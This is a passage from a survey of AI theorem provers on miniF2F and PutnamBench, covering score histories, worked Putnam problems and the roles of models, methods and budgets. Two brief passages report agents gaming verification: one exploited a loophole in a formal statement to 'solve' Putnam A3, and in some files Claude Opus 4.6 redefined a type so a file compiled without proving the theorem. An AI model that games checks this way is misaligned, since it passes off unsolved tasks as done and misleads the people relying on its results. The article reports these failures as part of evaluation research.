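Rute did not find this conclusive. A model that cannot repeat a proof word for word can still benefit from having seen it, for example by having learned which lemma was important. The first proof state is also just the theorem, so a model could recognise it from ordinary text.

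In the revised paper, Thakur and colleagues compared COPRA's 75 proofs with those in the miniF2F repository. Nineteen were for problems with no published Lean proof. Another 22 matched a published proof exactly, but all of these were one or two tactics long, such as a single call to `norm_num`. This is good evidence that COPRA wasn't copying Lean code, but little evidence about whether GPT-4 had seen informal solutions. One reason they give for not comparing COPRA directly with Draft, Sketch, and Prove is that language models have probably seen correct informal proofs of miniF2F problems. The same applies to GPT-4 inside COPRA, although adding informal proofs to the prompt helped it solve only two more problems.

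### What the models of 2023 lacked

General models had been trained on little Lean code. Their proofs often cited theorems that didn't exist, and Thakur and colleagues found that supplying the models with real theorems from mathlib reduced these errors.

Lean was also changing. Lean 3 encloses a proof between "begin" and "end" and separates tactics with commas, while Lean 4 uses "by" and line breaks. Many library names changed too. Older text used one version and newer text the other, so a model could easily mix them, and one line in the wrong version is enough to make a proof fail. COPRA's prompt begins with a statement that the work is in Lean 3.

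The third weakness was that the models started writing the proof immediately. The reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 worked through the problem first, and researchers soon trained similar models for Lean.

### Reasoning first, then writing the proof

Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, needed examples that combined informal reasoning with a formal proof. They had DeepSeek-V3, a general model, reason about each problem in English and write a Lean proof sketch with gaps, because general models were still bad at writing complete Lean proofs. A smaller prover with 7 billion parameters then tried to fill the gaps. The researchers kept problems that this prover couldn't solve in one piece but could solve gap by gap, and joined DeepSeek-V3's reasoning to the finished proofs. They used the resulting few hundred examples together with a larger set of proofs from expert iteration.

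The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own output. For each theorem, the model writes 32 answers, each with its reasoning and a proof. An answer scores 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 if not. Whereas expert iteration trains only on the successes, this method makes answers with above-average scores more probable and those with below-average scores less probable. If 8 of the 32 proofs pass, for example, the average is 0.25, so a valid proof is 0.75 above it and a failed one 0.25 below. If all 32 pass or all 32 fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that theorem. Ren and colleagues therefore chose problems that were hard for the model but solvable.

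The model's proofs often strayed from the plan in its reasoning, so early in training Ren and colleagues also penalised proofs that left out the planned lemmas. They report that this improved accuracy, especially on theorems that need many steps.

*Kimina-Prover Preview* (2025) presents a model that was trained in a similar way, starting from a general model with 72 billion parameters. According to Ren and colleagues, its developers made their first examples by working backward from finished proofs. They collected proofs in both English and Lean, then had a general model reconstruct the reasoning that could connect the two.

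These are the scores on the miniF2F test half, including those of Goedel-Prover-V2, which appeared a few months later:

| Model | Parameters | 1 attempt | 32 attempts | 8,192 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover Preview | 72 billion | 52.9% | 68.9% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, no written reasoning | 671 billion | 59.5% | 73.8% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, with reasoning | 671 billion | 61.9% | 82.4% | 88.9% |
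| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 8 billion | – | 84.6% | 90.2% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 32 billion | – | 88.1% | 92.2% |

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 can be prompted to write a proof with or without reasoning first, so comparing the two modes is a fairly direct test of what reasoning adds. The reasoning mode scored only 2.4 points higher with one attempt per problem, but 8.6 points higher with 32. Its answers were about nine times as long, averaging 6,752 tokens instead of 762. But 32 attempts with reasoning solved more problems than 1,024 attempts without it, which solved 76.7%, and used less than a third as much text. Reasoning may not explain the whole difference, because the reasoning mode also had the extra stage of reinforcement learning.

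Most of the problems the model still failed to solve were contest problems. It solved all 70 algebra test problems from the MATH dataset, but only 10 of the 20 from the IMO.

The scores are not strictly comparable with those of 2022. Ren and colleagues and the Goedel-Prover-V2 developers both used a version of miniF2F in which Kimina-Prover's developers had corrected some faulty statements. The newer models also worked in Lean 4, with a larger library.

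### Corrections as part of the training

*Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) added Baldur's idea of repair to a reasoning model. When a proof fails, the model receives Lean's error messages and its own earlier reasoning, then writes a new version. During reinforcement learning, half of the tasks were to write a proof and half were to correct one.

With two rounds of corrections, the larger model's score with 32 attempts rose from 88.1% to 90.4%. Each attempt could now contain three proofs instead of one, but the limit on its total length rose only from 30,000 to 40,000 tokens. Doubling the number of attempts to 64 without corrections raised the score only to 89.8%, so the extra proofs alone do not seem to explain the gain. When Lin and colleagues allowed five rounds and a much longer text, the score with 32 attempts reached 92.7%, slightly more than the model achieved with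 8,192 attempts and no corrections. The score fell significantly when they left out the error messages, as it had for Baldur.

Lin and colleagues also generated training problems of suitable difficulty. If the prover failed to solve a problem, a general model proposed easier versions of it, and if the prover succeeded, the general model proposed harder ones. They also took the goals that failed proofs left open and used them as new, often easier theorems. Some of these goals are false, so they added the negation of each as well. Faulty statements had been a problem in an older training set, where more than 80% of a sample of unsolved problems were misformalised.

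Late in training, the model's score with one attempt kept rising, but its score with 32 attempts fell because its answers had become too similar. Lin and colleagues restored some variety by averaging the model's parameters with those it had before training.

The version with 8 billion parameters outscored DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which is more than 80 times larger. But its first training examples were proofs written by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, so the result doesn't show that a small model could have reached that score without a larger one.

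### General coding agents

By the end of 2025, general models no longer needed special training to use Lean. A coding agent, which is a general model that can edit files, run commands and read the results, can use a proof assistant like any other programming tool.

Patel (2025), in *The Three Horsemen*, describes tests at G-Research with agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The agent had short instructions to replace the "sorry" in a file with a valid proof and compile the file to check it, without adding axioms or changing definitions. A separate program then verified the result. On PutnamBench, where the seven provers of 2024 had solved six problems between them, the best set-up solved 213, almost a third of the benchmark, and all the set-ups together solved 220. Neither special tools for Lean nor an AI-written English proof given as a hint made much difference. Patel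 considers the simplicity of the method more important than the score.

*Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) gives Claude Code additional tools, including a search engine for Lean libraries, a tool that writes detailed informal proofs and another that consults other language models. Using Claude Opus 4.5, it solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam. The exam took place after the model's release, so the model's training data can't have included the solutions.

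In *Agentic approach for neural theorem proving in Rocq*, Baudart, Gallego Arias and colleagues (2026) tried the same 12 problems in Rocq, formerly called Coq. They gave Claude Code, now running Claude Opus 4.6, a set of Rocq tools and turned off web search. They prompted it to set up a team of agents, including a mathematician, an expert in formal verification and a devil's advocate. It worked without human help, apart from restarts after crashes and usage limits.

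It solved 10 of the 12 problems, in 5,542 lines of code. The first four took less than two hours, but it finished one of the others only after 46 hours. The whole run used 1.9 billion tokens and cost $5,279. The first five solutions took about 100 million tokens, and the last five took about ten times as many.

The agent usually wrote a complete proof, compiled it and fixed the errors. About half of its compilations failed. Going through a proof tactic by tactic was useful only for debugging particular goals. Rocq's standard automation solved none of the Putnam problems, but it solved 53 of the 244 test problems in a new Rocq version of miniF2F, about a fifth, which is similar to the share solved by the standard tactics of Lean and Isabelle.

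One of the ten proofs was valid but didn't solve the intended problem. For A3, which is about a game in which the player who cannot move loses, the agent had exploited a loophole in the formal statement. It fixed this in a later session. The agent had also failed to solve two problems, B6 and A5. It solved B6 after receiving a Lean proof to work from. Work on A5, a counting problem, grew into a Rocq library of about 17,600 lines that follows two sections of a standard combinatorics textbook.

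## Seven approaches tested on Putnam problems

By mid-2024, provers of every kind had scores on miniF2F or on the library of a proof assistant. Tsoukalas and colleagues chose seven of them for the first test on PutnamBench: a general model that wrote whole proofs from a prompt; the GPT-4 agent COPRA; the step prover ReProver; the pipeline Draft, Sketch, and Prove; the hammers Sledgehammer and CoqHammer; and Tactician, which copies tactics from earlier proofs. Tsoukalas and colleagues call the general model GPT-4 in the paper but specify on the benchmark's website that it was GPT-4o, a later version. COPRA and the sketch pipeline used the same model. All the provers received statements with the correct answer filled in.

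| Proof assistant | Prover | Budget per problem | Solved | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | GPT-4o | 10 whole proofs | 1 of 640 | 1988 B1 |
| Lean | COPRA | One search, 60 queries | 1 of 640 | 1988 B1 |
| Lean | ReProver, with or without retrieval | One search, standard settings | 0 of 640 | – |
| Isabelle | GPT-4o | 10 whole proofs | 1 of 640 | 1986 B1 |
| Isabelle | Draft, Sketch, and Prove | 10 attempts | 4 of 640 | 1971 B1, 1986 B1, 1995 A1, 2001 A1 |
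| Isabelle | Sledgehammer | 120 seconds | 3 of 640 | 1971 B1, 2001 A1, 2012 A2 |
| Coq | GPT-4o | 10 whole proofs | 1 of 412 | 1988 B1 |
| Coq | COPRA | One search, 60 queries | 1 of 412 | 1988 B1 |
| Coq | Tactician | 600 seconds | 0 of 412 | – |
| Coq | CoqHammer | 120 seconds, 8 threads | 0 of 412 | – |

Together, the provers solved six of the 640 problems (0.9%). They solved five only in Isabelle and the sixth only in Lean and Coq.

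The table doesn't rank the provers, because their budgets are in different units: whole proofs for GPT-4o, single tactics for COPRA, and time for the hammers and Tactician. CoqHammer divides its 120 seconds into 100 for the external solvers, 15 for rebuilding the proof and 5 for one of its own tactics. In the forum thread that Tsoukalas and colleagues opened about the benchmark, Jason Rute reported that the success rate of another Coq prover, Graph2Tac, grew roughly with the logarithm of the time it had. Each doubling of the time adds about the same number of proofs, so which of two provers solves more problems can depend on their budgets.

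Draft, Sketch, and Prove probably fell further short of its best performance than the other approaches did. Jiang and colleagues gave it 100 attempts per problem on miniF2F. On PutnamBench it had 10, at a temperature of 0.1, which tends to make the attempts similar. It solved four problems, but it uses Sledgehammer to fill gaps in its proofs, and Sledgehammer solved two of the four on its own. The approaches solved so few problems that one lucky sample could change their ranking.

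More attempts per problem would probably not have changed the overall result much on their own. In March 2025, the best score on the Lean problems was still only 8 of 657, achieved by Self-Play Theorem Prover with up to 4,096 attempts at each.

### Putnam 1988 B1

The problem that GPT-4o and COPRA solved in both Lean and Coq is the one about composite numbers. For integers a, b ≥ 2, the prover must find positive integers x, y and z with

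ab = xy + xz + yz + 1.

If z = 1, the right-hand side is xy + x + y + 1 = (x + 1)(y + 1), so x = a − 1 and y = b − 1 work. Both are positive because a and b are at least 2. Scholes (1998), in *Putnam 1988*, labels the problem "trivial" and solves it in one line. Kedlaya, Poonen and Vakil (2002), in *The William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition 1985–2000*, report that it was one of the two problems on which leading contestants scored highest over 16 years of exams.

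GPT-4o solved the Lean version on the first of its ten attempts. Its proof has nine tactics, and the only one that requires thought is `use a - 1, b - 1, 1`, which gives the values of x, y and z. Then `constructor` separates the conditions, `linarith` proves that the three numbers are positive, and `ring` checks the equation.

COPRA had more trouble in Coq. It first chose the values 1, 1 and ab − 1. These make the equation false, but the choice looks like progress because the other three conditions are provable. COPRA didn't replace it until step 32 of the search, when it tried a − 1, 1 and b − 1. Backtracking had added only five problems to COPRA's score on miniF2F, but this search would have failed without it.

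ReProver never found suitable values. Tsoukalas and colleagues suggest that a small model may not predict that the right values will satisfy the equation after simplification. The benefit of choosing them appears only several tactics later, but a step prover has to give the tactic that supplies them a reasonable probability beforehand.

The formal statement gives little more help than the original, because the exam's wording also defines a composite number as a product ab. Ralph Furman, who later tested other models on this problem, thought the formal version slightly easier because writing the composite number as ab suggests the substitution.

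### Three problems about an unknown operation

Sledgehammer solved only three problems in PutnamBench, all about magmas. A magma is a set with a binary operation, which is a rule that combines any two elements into a third. PutnamBench contained no other problems about magmas.

In Putnam 2001 A1, the operation satisfies (a ⋆ b) ⋆ a = b for all a and b, and the task is to prove that a ⋆ (b ⋆ a) = b. The solution by Scholes (2001), in *62nd Putnam 2001*, works out one expression in two ways:

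((b ⋆ a) ⋆ b) ⋆ (b ⋆ a)

The hypothesis is that (p ⋆ q) ⋆ p = q for all p and q. Its left side matches the whole expression ((b ⋆ a) ⋆ b) ⋆ (b ⋆ a) when p is b ⋆ a and q is b, so the expression equals b. It also matches just the part (b ⋆ a) ⋆ b when p is b and q is a. That part equals a, so the whole expression also equals a ⋆ (b ⋆ a). Therefore a ⋆ (b ⋆ a) = b, which is the theorem.

A solver can find this expression mechanically, while a student has to think of it. Solvers for first-order logic combine equations by finding where the left side of one fits inside another. There is only one non-trivial way to fit the hypothesis inside a copy of itself, and the resulting equation is the theorem. The problem needs no arithmetic, induction or library theorems, so it avoids most of hammers' usual weaknesses. It was also easy for good students. *The William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition*,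 a page of exam results, lists full marks for 189 of the top 200 contestants.

GPT-4o's attempts show how much the external solvers helped. The successful Isabelle sketch and a failed Lean proof start with the same claim, (a ⋆ (b ⋆ a)) ⋆ a = b ⋆ a, which is the hypothesis with b ⋆ a in place of b. Isabelle's automation proved it, but in Lean GPT-4o had to justify it without a hammer. It tried to move the brackets, which requires associativity, apparently assuming that any operation written as multiplication in Lean is associative. The notation guarantees only that the operation exists.

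In Putnam 1971 B1, the operation satisfies a ⋆ a = a and (a ⋆ b) ⋆ c = (b ⋆ c) ⋆ a, and the task is to show that it is commutative and associative. The argument in *32nd Putnam 1971* (Scholes, 2001) comes down to one chain of equations:

b ⋆ a = (b ⋆ a) ⋆ (b ⋆ a) = ((b ⋆ a) ⋆ b) ⋆ a = (b ⋆ a) ⋆ a = (a ⋆ a) ⋆ b = a ⋆ b.

Each equality uses one or both of the given rules. Once we know the operation is commutative, the second rule gives associativity, since (a ⋆ b) ⋆ c = (b ⋆ c) ⋆ a = a ⋆ (b ⋆ c). The sketch pipeline also solved this problem. In one failed attempt, GPT-4o wrote a longer argument with mistakes, even though Sledgehammer could prove the theorem in a single call.

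Of the three problems, the sketch pipeline missed only Putnam 2012 A2. In that problem, the operation ⋆ is commutative and associative, and for every x and y there is some z with x ⋆ z = y. The task is to show that if a ⋆ c = b ⋆ c, then a = b. One proof starts with an element e such that a ⋆ e = a. Every element has the form a ⋆ w, so e leaves every element unchanged. The hypothesis also gives an element d with c ⋆ d = e. Combining both sides of a ⋆ c = b ⋆ c with d gives a ⋆ e = b ⋆ e, so a = b. The hypothesis provides both of the new elements this proof needs, e and d, whereas nothing in the statement of 1988 B1 provides a − 1 and b − 1.

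### Two problems that Sledgehammer missed

The sketch pipeline solved two problems that Sledgehammer could not solve alone. One was Putnam 1995 A1, which concerns a set S of real numbers that is closed under multiplication, so the product of any two elements of S is also in S. S is split into two disjoint parts, T and U, and the product of any three elements of the same part is also in that part. The task is to show that at least one of T and U is closed under multiplication.

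Scholes (1998), in *Putnam 1995*, calls this problem trivial too. Suppose that neither part is closed. Then T has elements t₁ and t₂ whose product is in U, and U has elements u₁ and u₂ whose product is in T. So t₁t₂u₁u₂ is in T, because it is the product of t₁, t₂ and u₁u₂, which are all in T. But it is also in U, because t₁t₂, u₁ and u₂ are all in U, so we have a contradiction.

GPT-4o's sketch assumes the theorem is false and names the four elements, but omits their product. It states that t₁t₂t₃ is in T for every t₃ in T, and then that it is also in U. The second claim is odd, since it holds only because the assumptions contradict each other. The automatic prover justified it using facts about u₁ and u₂, which amounts to choosing u₁u₂ as t₃. The prover thus apparently supplied the decisive product missing from the sketch's plan. Tsoukalas and colleagues add that GPT-4o may have seen informal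 solutions to the problem in its training data.

The other problem, Putnam 1986 B1, starts with a rectangle of base b and height h inside a circle of radius 1. An isosceles triangle fills part of the region between one base of the rectangle and the circle, and contestants had to find the h that gives the triangle and the rectangle the same area. The formal statement already contains most of the solution. It supplies the equation

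b · h = ½ · b · (1 − h/2)

and the answer, h = 2/5. Dividing by b leaves h = ½ − h/4, so h = 2/5. The prover doesn't have to work out the triangle's height or use the circle at all. GPT-4o wrote a complete Isabelle proof of this theorem without a hammer. Sledgehammer may have failed because the equation contains the product of two unknowns, which its solvers handle less well than linear arithmetic.

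Each of the Putnam's two sessions runs roughly from easier to harder problems. Five of the six solved problems come first in their session, and the other, 2012 A2, comes second. Two of the six are from unusually easy years, 1986 and 1988. Kedlaya and colleagues list median scores of 19 and 16 out of 120 for those years, the highest between 1985 and 2000, a period when the median was 3 or less in most years. Tsoukalas and colleagues say that, anecdotally, the solved problems are among the easiest ever set.

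### What went wrong on the others

The language models often wrote Lean 3 code for PutnamBench's Lean problems, which use Lean 4. GPT-4o mixed the two versions even though Tsoukalas and colleagues warned it at length in the prompt and gave examples of names and commands that had changed. In a 2011 problem about differentiable functions, COPRA tried to cite `differentiable_at.div`, a Lean 3 theorem name that Lean 4 did not recognise. The correct name probably wouldn't have helped much, because the theorem concerns the derivative of a quotient and the prover had to show that the function g is differentiable.

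A later test shows that a proof with a correct idea could fail because of errors in its Lean code. In March 2025, Tsoukalas and colleagues gave four newer general models one attempt at each of the 657 Lean problems. After a correction to the evaluation code, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking had each solved one problem, and o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved none. Tsoukalas also posted a failed proof of 1988 B1 by each model. All four proofs used correct values for x, y and z. But o3-mini and Gemini used `split`, the Lean 3 command for separating the conditions, and DeepSeek R1 did not introduce the hypotheses a ≥ 2 and b ≥ 2. When another participant let Claude 3.7 Sonnet revise its proof using Lean's error messages, it solved the problem.

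Both symbolic tools, CoqHammer and Tactician, scored zero in Coq. Tsoukalas and colleagues attribute CoqHammer's result to Coq's complex logic, but the libraries may also have contributed. The Coq statements rely mainly on a family of libraries called MathComp, whereas the developers of both tools had tested them on Coq's standard library.

Coq's logic is a difficulty mainly for hammers, because a language model writes Coq proofs directly and needs no translation into first-order logic. In *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 proved 198 of the 244 miniF2F test problems (81%) in Rocq, as Coq is now called, with only the compiler as a tool. Six of its 46 unsuccessful files showed a new kind of failure, in which the file compiled but the model had redefined a type to get around the theorem.

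### From 30–40% to less than 1%

Draft, Sketch, and Prove solved 39.3% of the miniF2F test problems, COPRA 29.1% and ReProver 25.0%. On PutnamBench, they solved 0.6%, 0.2% and none. Sledgehammer's share fell proportionally less, from 10.4% to 0.5%. It solved about a quarter as many problems as Draft, Sketch, and Prove on miniF2F but three-quarters as many on PutnamBench, because half of the six PutnamBench problems that any approach solved were of the kind that suits Sledgehammer best.

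The problems themselves probably account for most of the drop, though the different budgets and the move to Lean 4 account for part of it. Two-thirds of the miniF2F test set is school and custom exercises, and the early provers solved mainly these. GPT-f in Lean solved about 71 test problems with eight attempts, and Zheng and colleagues report that it solved 60 of the 130 from the MATH dataset. If both counts come from the same runs, it solved only about 11 of the other 114, which include all the contest problems. Thakur and colleagues similarly found that IMO problems and proofs by induction were hard for both COPRA and ReProver. PutnamBench lacks miniF2F's easy exercises, so its scores are closer to these provers' results on the harder part of miniF2F.

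Many Putnam problems also use undergraduate concepts that a prover has to handle in the form in which the library defines them. Problem A5 of 1980 is to prove that for any nonconstant polynomial P, only finitely many real numbers x satisfy

∫₀ˣ P(t) sin t dt = ∫₀ˣ P(t) cos t dt = 0.

One solution uses a second polynomial, Q = P − P″ + P⁗ − …, which has finitely many terms because repeated differentiation eventually gives zero. Then Q + Q″ = P, which makes it possible to work out both integrals. Squaring and adding the two resulting equations removes the sines and cosines:

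Q(x)² + Q′(x)² = Q(0)² + Q′(0)².

The left side is a nonconstant polynomial, so it takes the value on the right at only finitely many points. To prove this formally, the prover has to come up with Q and find library theorems about integrals, derivatives and roots of polynomials. MiniF2F problems almost never require both.

The Coq version of this problem was impossible to prove anyway. The printed statement integrates over all t with 0 ≤ t ≤ x. If x is negative, there are no such t, so both integrals are zero and every negative x counts as a solution. The set of solutions is therefore infinite, which makes the theorem false.

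A problem can also be out of reach when its statement uses only simple concepts. Problem B2 of 2006 starts with a set of n real numbers, where n is positive. The task is to show that some nonempty subset has a sum within 1/(n + 1) of an integer. A standard proof goes as follows:

1. Put the numbers in any order and form the sums s₁, s₂, …, sₙ of the first one, the first two, and so on.
2. Keep only the part of each sum after the decimal point, and divide the interval from 0 to 1 into n + 1 equal pieces.
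3. If one of these fractional parts is in the first or last piece, the corresponding sum is close enough to an integer.
4. Otherwise, the n fractional parts lie in the n − 1 middle pieces, so two of them share a piece. The difference between those two sums is close enough to an integer, and it is the sum of the numbers added between them.

The ordering, running sums, fractional parts and pieces do not appear in the theorem statement. A prover has to invent them all and then combine them, and no step looks useful until most of the others are in place. In 1988 B1, by contrast, standard tactics can finish the proof once x, y and z are chosen. Zheng and colleagues had found that even on miniF2F, GPT-f rarely managed more than two non-trivial steps.

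### The two diagnoses

Tsoukalas and colleagues attribute the failures to two weaknesses. Provers could join standard steps common in their training data, but they often failed to invent new lemmas and combine them into an intricate proof. They also often failed to use the deep knowledge in mathematical libraries. In slides for a 2024 workshop, the researchers predicted that progress on the benchmark would require "significant breakthroughs" in both areas. On the project website, they also name weak logical reasoning and the small amount of text available in formal languages as problems for language models.

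The six successes fit the first diagnosis well. None needed a substantial lemma, and only 1988 B1 required inventing an expression. The evidence for the second is less direct. ReProver scored zero with and without premise retrieval, so its results don't show whether retrieval helps. Sledgehammer can draw on tens of thousands of library facts, yet it solved only problems that follow from their hypotheses alone. It may have chosen the wrong facts, or no choice of facts may have been enough without a new idea. In a problem like 1980 A5, a prover can't make good use of the library until it has found Q, so a failed attempt doesn't show which of the two weaknesses stopped it.

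## What the low success rates showed and what they did not

In July 2024, seven approaches together solved fewer than 1% of the problems in PutnamBench. By August 2026, a single program had solved all of them. The early failures have three obvious explanations: the language models were too weak, the provers lacked methods that later ones had, or they had too little computing time. These explanations can be tested against the scores published in between, but not completely separated.

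### From 6 problems to 672

Cao and colleagues list the PutnamBench scores of early 2025. That July, Chen, Gu and colleagues' *Seed-Prover* (2025) presented a ByteDance system that was the first to solve more than half of the benchmark. Chen, Chen and colleagues' *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) describes its successor and compares the other leading provers of that autumn. Logical Intelligence published a report after each run of its Aleph prover. The following history draws on these sources.

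| Date | Prover | Solved | Budget per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Seven approaches combined | 6 of 640 | At most 10 proofs, 60 queries or 10 minutes each |
| April 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 49 of 658 | 1,024 proofs |
| June 2025 | DSP+ | 24 of 644 | 128 attempts |
| July 2025 | Seed-Prover | 331 of 657 | 18 GPU-days |
| August 2025 | Goedel-Prover-V2 | 86 of 660 | 64 attempts |
| September 2025 | Hilbert | 462 of 660 | 1,840 attempts on average |
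| November 2025 | AlphaProof | 56.1% | About 500 days on one of Google's AI chips |
| 30 November 2025 | Aleph | 500 of 660 | $100 |
| December 2025 | Seed-Prover 1.5 | 580 of 660 | 10 GPU-days |
| 22 December 2025 | Aleph | 637 of 672 | $300 |
| 6 January 2026 | Aleph | 668 of 672 | $1,000 |
| 25 August 2026 | Aleph | 672 of 672 | A further $500 for the last few |

The benchmark grew by 5% over this period, with the last 12 problems coming from the December 2025 exam, but this hardly matters compared with the change in the scores. The budgets matter more, and they are reported in units that nobody can convert exactly. In a discussion that Xue (2026) started on the Lean community's forum, one participant argued that pass@k is no longer well defined, because a model can now compile its proof, read the errors and revise any number of times before submitting. Counted by submissions, Aleph made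 one attempt at each problem per run, but for one problem that attempt included 37,061 Lean checks.

Aleph's perfect score combines several runs, each on the problems left over from the one before. The second run had a higher spending limit and used more expensive models. Aleph's corrections to faulty statements also turned some failures into successes. Of the problems it solved, 15 of the 137 in the second run and 12 of the 31 in the third had corrected statements.

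### More attempts and more time

DeepSeek-Prover-V2's results suggest that small budgets were not the main obstacle, since many more attempts with the same model added relatively few solutions. It solved 22 problems with 32 attempts at each, 33 with 128 attempts and 49 with 1,024, which is five or six more problems for every doubling. At that rate, it would have needed more than a hundred further doublings to solve the rest. That extrapolation is too long to take literally, but repeating the same kind of attempt was clearly not a practical way to solve the benchmark.

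Newer provers also did better with less computation. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 249 more problems than its predecessor with a little over half the GPU time. AlphaProof used about 500 chip-days per problem and scored far below Seed-Prover 1.5, although the two systems ran on different kinds of chips.

Extra computation helps a prover much more when the prover has a good way to use it. In its light setting, Seed-Prover revised each proof up to 8 to 16 times in response to Lean's errors, and solved 201 problems. In its medium setting, which used more computation, it also worked separately on the lemmas it had failed to prove, and solved 331, so some of the gain came from a better procedure. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved roughly the same number of additional problems each time its computation doubled. It solved most of them in the first few hours, but the hardest took up to 53 hours.

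Aleph shows the same pattern. Even excluding the corrected statements and all 12 problems from the new exam, in its second run it solved at least 110 problems that it had failed to solve for $100. The more expensive models may account for part of this.

Aleph's average proof took 6 hours and 9 minutes and 2,538 Lean checks, and cost $73.98. That is about 250 times as many checks as GPT-4o's 10 proofs per problem needed in 2024, and about 185 times as long as Sledgehammer's two minutes. At the high end, one problem took 69 hours and another cost $1,468.74. At the low end, the quickest proof took two and a half minutes, the fewest Lean checks for any proof was 4, and the lowest cost was 9 cents. So a good enough prover could have solved at least some of the problems on a 2024 budget.

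Tsoukalas and colleagues knew that their budgets were small. They thought COPRA might solve more problems with more queries, but GPT-4 was too expensive for them to test this. Aleph's 672 proofs cost $49,713.80 in total, including failed attempts at most of the problems.

A more recent test shows the effect of a larger budget on a single problem. Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) is a benmark of advanced undergraduate and graduate mathematics in Lean, scored on 100 private problems. Aleph first ran with limits of $75 and 90 minutes per problem and proved 99. On the remaining problem, from an algebraic geometry textbook, it reached the spending limit and returned a proof with a gap. It failed in the same way in three more attempts with the same limits. With limits of $500 and 24 hours, it found a proof for $113 in 69 minutes. This was within the original time limit, so time had not been the obstacle.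 The larger budget changed the result for only one of the 100 problems.

### The same tools with newer models

ProofBench also tests the models fairly directly. Vals AI gives every general model the same tools, a search engine for mathlib and a way to run Lean code. Each model has 40 turns per problem and can submit one final proof. Most of the difference between two scores should therefore come from the models.

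| Model | Problems proved | Cost per problem | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 26% | $0.78 | 704,000 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 99% | $0.78 | 389,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 77% | $1.37 | 1,690,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | $0.56 | 420,000 |

The newer Gemini model solved almost four times as many problems as the older one at the same cost per problem. Sonnet 5.5 solved more problems than Sonnet 5 while using a quarter as much text. A better model can thus make up for a smaller budget, so a lack of computing time was probably not the main limitation of the 2024 provers.

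However, a model that is good at mathematics can still score low on ProofBench. Vals AI found that nearly all the proofs DeepSeek V4 submitted were correct, but it scored only 16% because it usually ran out of turns before submitting anything. Other models kept searching for theorems that did not exist. Part of the improvement in models has been in their ability to manage long tasks.

Models and methods have become harder to tell apart because models now learn in training to manage searches that researchers once had to program. In COPRA, a separate program managed the search for GPT-4, whereas a model in ProofBench controls when it searches, tests or starts again.

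PutnamBench offers a rougher version of the same test. Hilbert solved 462 problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro as its planner. Wizwand's *Formal Theorem Proving on PutnamBench*, a page that collects published scores, also lists a score of 88 for a version that used the open model gpt-oss-120b. This secondary source is weak evidence, and the two versions may have differed in other ways. But if the figure is right, Hilbert's elaborate procedure added little without a strong planner, since Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 86 by itself.

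### Lemmas and library search

DSP+ comes closest to testing the opposite case, an old method with newer models. It solved 15 of 644 problems with 32 attempts at each, and 24 with 128 attempts. The original pipeline had solved 4 of 640 with 10 attempts. A version of DSP+ that also tried a different model for the drafts solved 25.

With newer models, a better way of filling gaps and more than ten times as many attempts, the pipeline solved six times as many problems, but still less than 4% of the benchmark. Within three months, Seed-Prover had solved 331 and Hilbert 462. Both can keep working on a lemma that turns out to be hard, whereas DSP+ divides a problem only once. This suggests that the old pipeline lacked something important. The comparison isn't controlled, because Seed-Prover had special training, and Hilbert used a stronger planner and far more computation.

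Seed-Prover's main change was to write lemmas as separate theorems before the main proof, so Lean can check each one by itself. If the main proof fails, the system keeps the proved lemmas and can combine them with lemmas from other attempts. This matters most when a proof needs several ideas, because Seed-Prover can collect them one at a time, while a prover that writes the whole proof at once has to get them all right in the same attempt.

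For the hardest olympiad problems, Seed-Prover looked for lemmas before it had any plan for a proof. Given an equation about an unknown function, it might conjecture that the function never takes the same value twice, or that it always increases. By default it generated 5,000 such conjectures per problem and tried to prove or disprove each. It then used a few hundred of the proved ones in the main proof. Lemmas that it had proved in only a small share of its attempts were often crucial. Draft, Sketch, and Prove can't work this way, because it starts from a complete informal proof.

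This is good support for the view Tsoukalas and colleagues held in 2024, that provers failed because they could not invent lemmas and combine them. Aleph's statistics also support it. The following averages come from the reports on its first, second and third runs.

| Limit | Newly solved | Lemmas and theorems per proof | Lines of Lean | Lean checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 500 | 15 | 730 | 1,841 |
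| $300 | 137 | 26 | 1,285 | 4,241 |
| $1,000 | 31 | 33 | 1,887 | 6,569 |

The problems that Aleph solved last took more than twice as many lemmas as those it solved first. By contrast, the Lean proof that GPT-4o found in 2024 had nine tactics and no lemmas. Lemma counts overstate the number of ideas, because many lemmas in a formal proof only state what a person would take for granted.

Tsoukalas and colleagues also thought that provers made too little use of the libraries. Later evidence is mixed. Seed-Prover 1.5 can search mathlib at any point, but it searched only once or twice per attempt on Putnam problems, compared with about ten times on a set of harder algebra problems. In later versions of the model, searches became rarer while scores kept rising. Its developers think the model had learned the theorems it used to look up. A proof about integrals or matrices still has to cite the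 right theorems, so knowledge of the library was probably necessary. For Putnam problems, a good search tool seems to have mattered less than having already learned the library's contents.

The scores don't show how much of the improvement came from models, methods or budgets, because nearly every advance on PutnamBench changed all three. These factors also depend on each other. A long search is useful only if the prover can keep partial results, and error messages help only if the model can use them. Training a model on proofs that Lean has checked is itself a method, and it requires a great deal of computation. Running GPT-4o inside Aleph at $74 per problem would help to separate the causes, as would limiting a model from late 2026 to ten whole-proof attempts per problem with no feedback. None of the results above comes from such an experiment.

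Still, it is fairly safe to conclude that more attempts would not have been enough without better models. Methods built around lemmas very probably helped, and large budgets probably mattered most for the problems that were still unsolved at the end.

### An exam that the models could not have seen

Memory alone can't explain the rise in success rates, since the solutions to most of the problems were already online in 2024. But the later provers could have benefited more than the earlier ones from remembering solutions and translating them into Lean.

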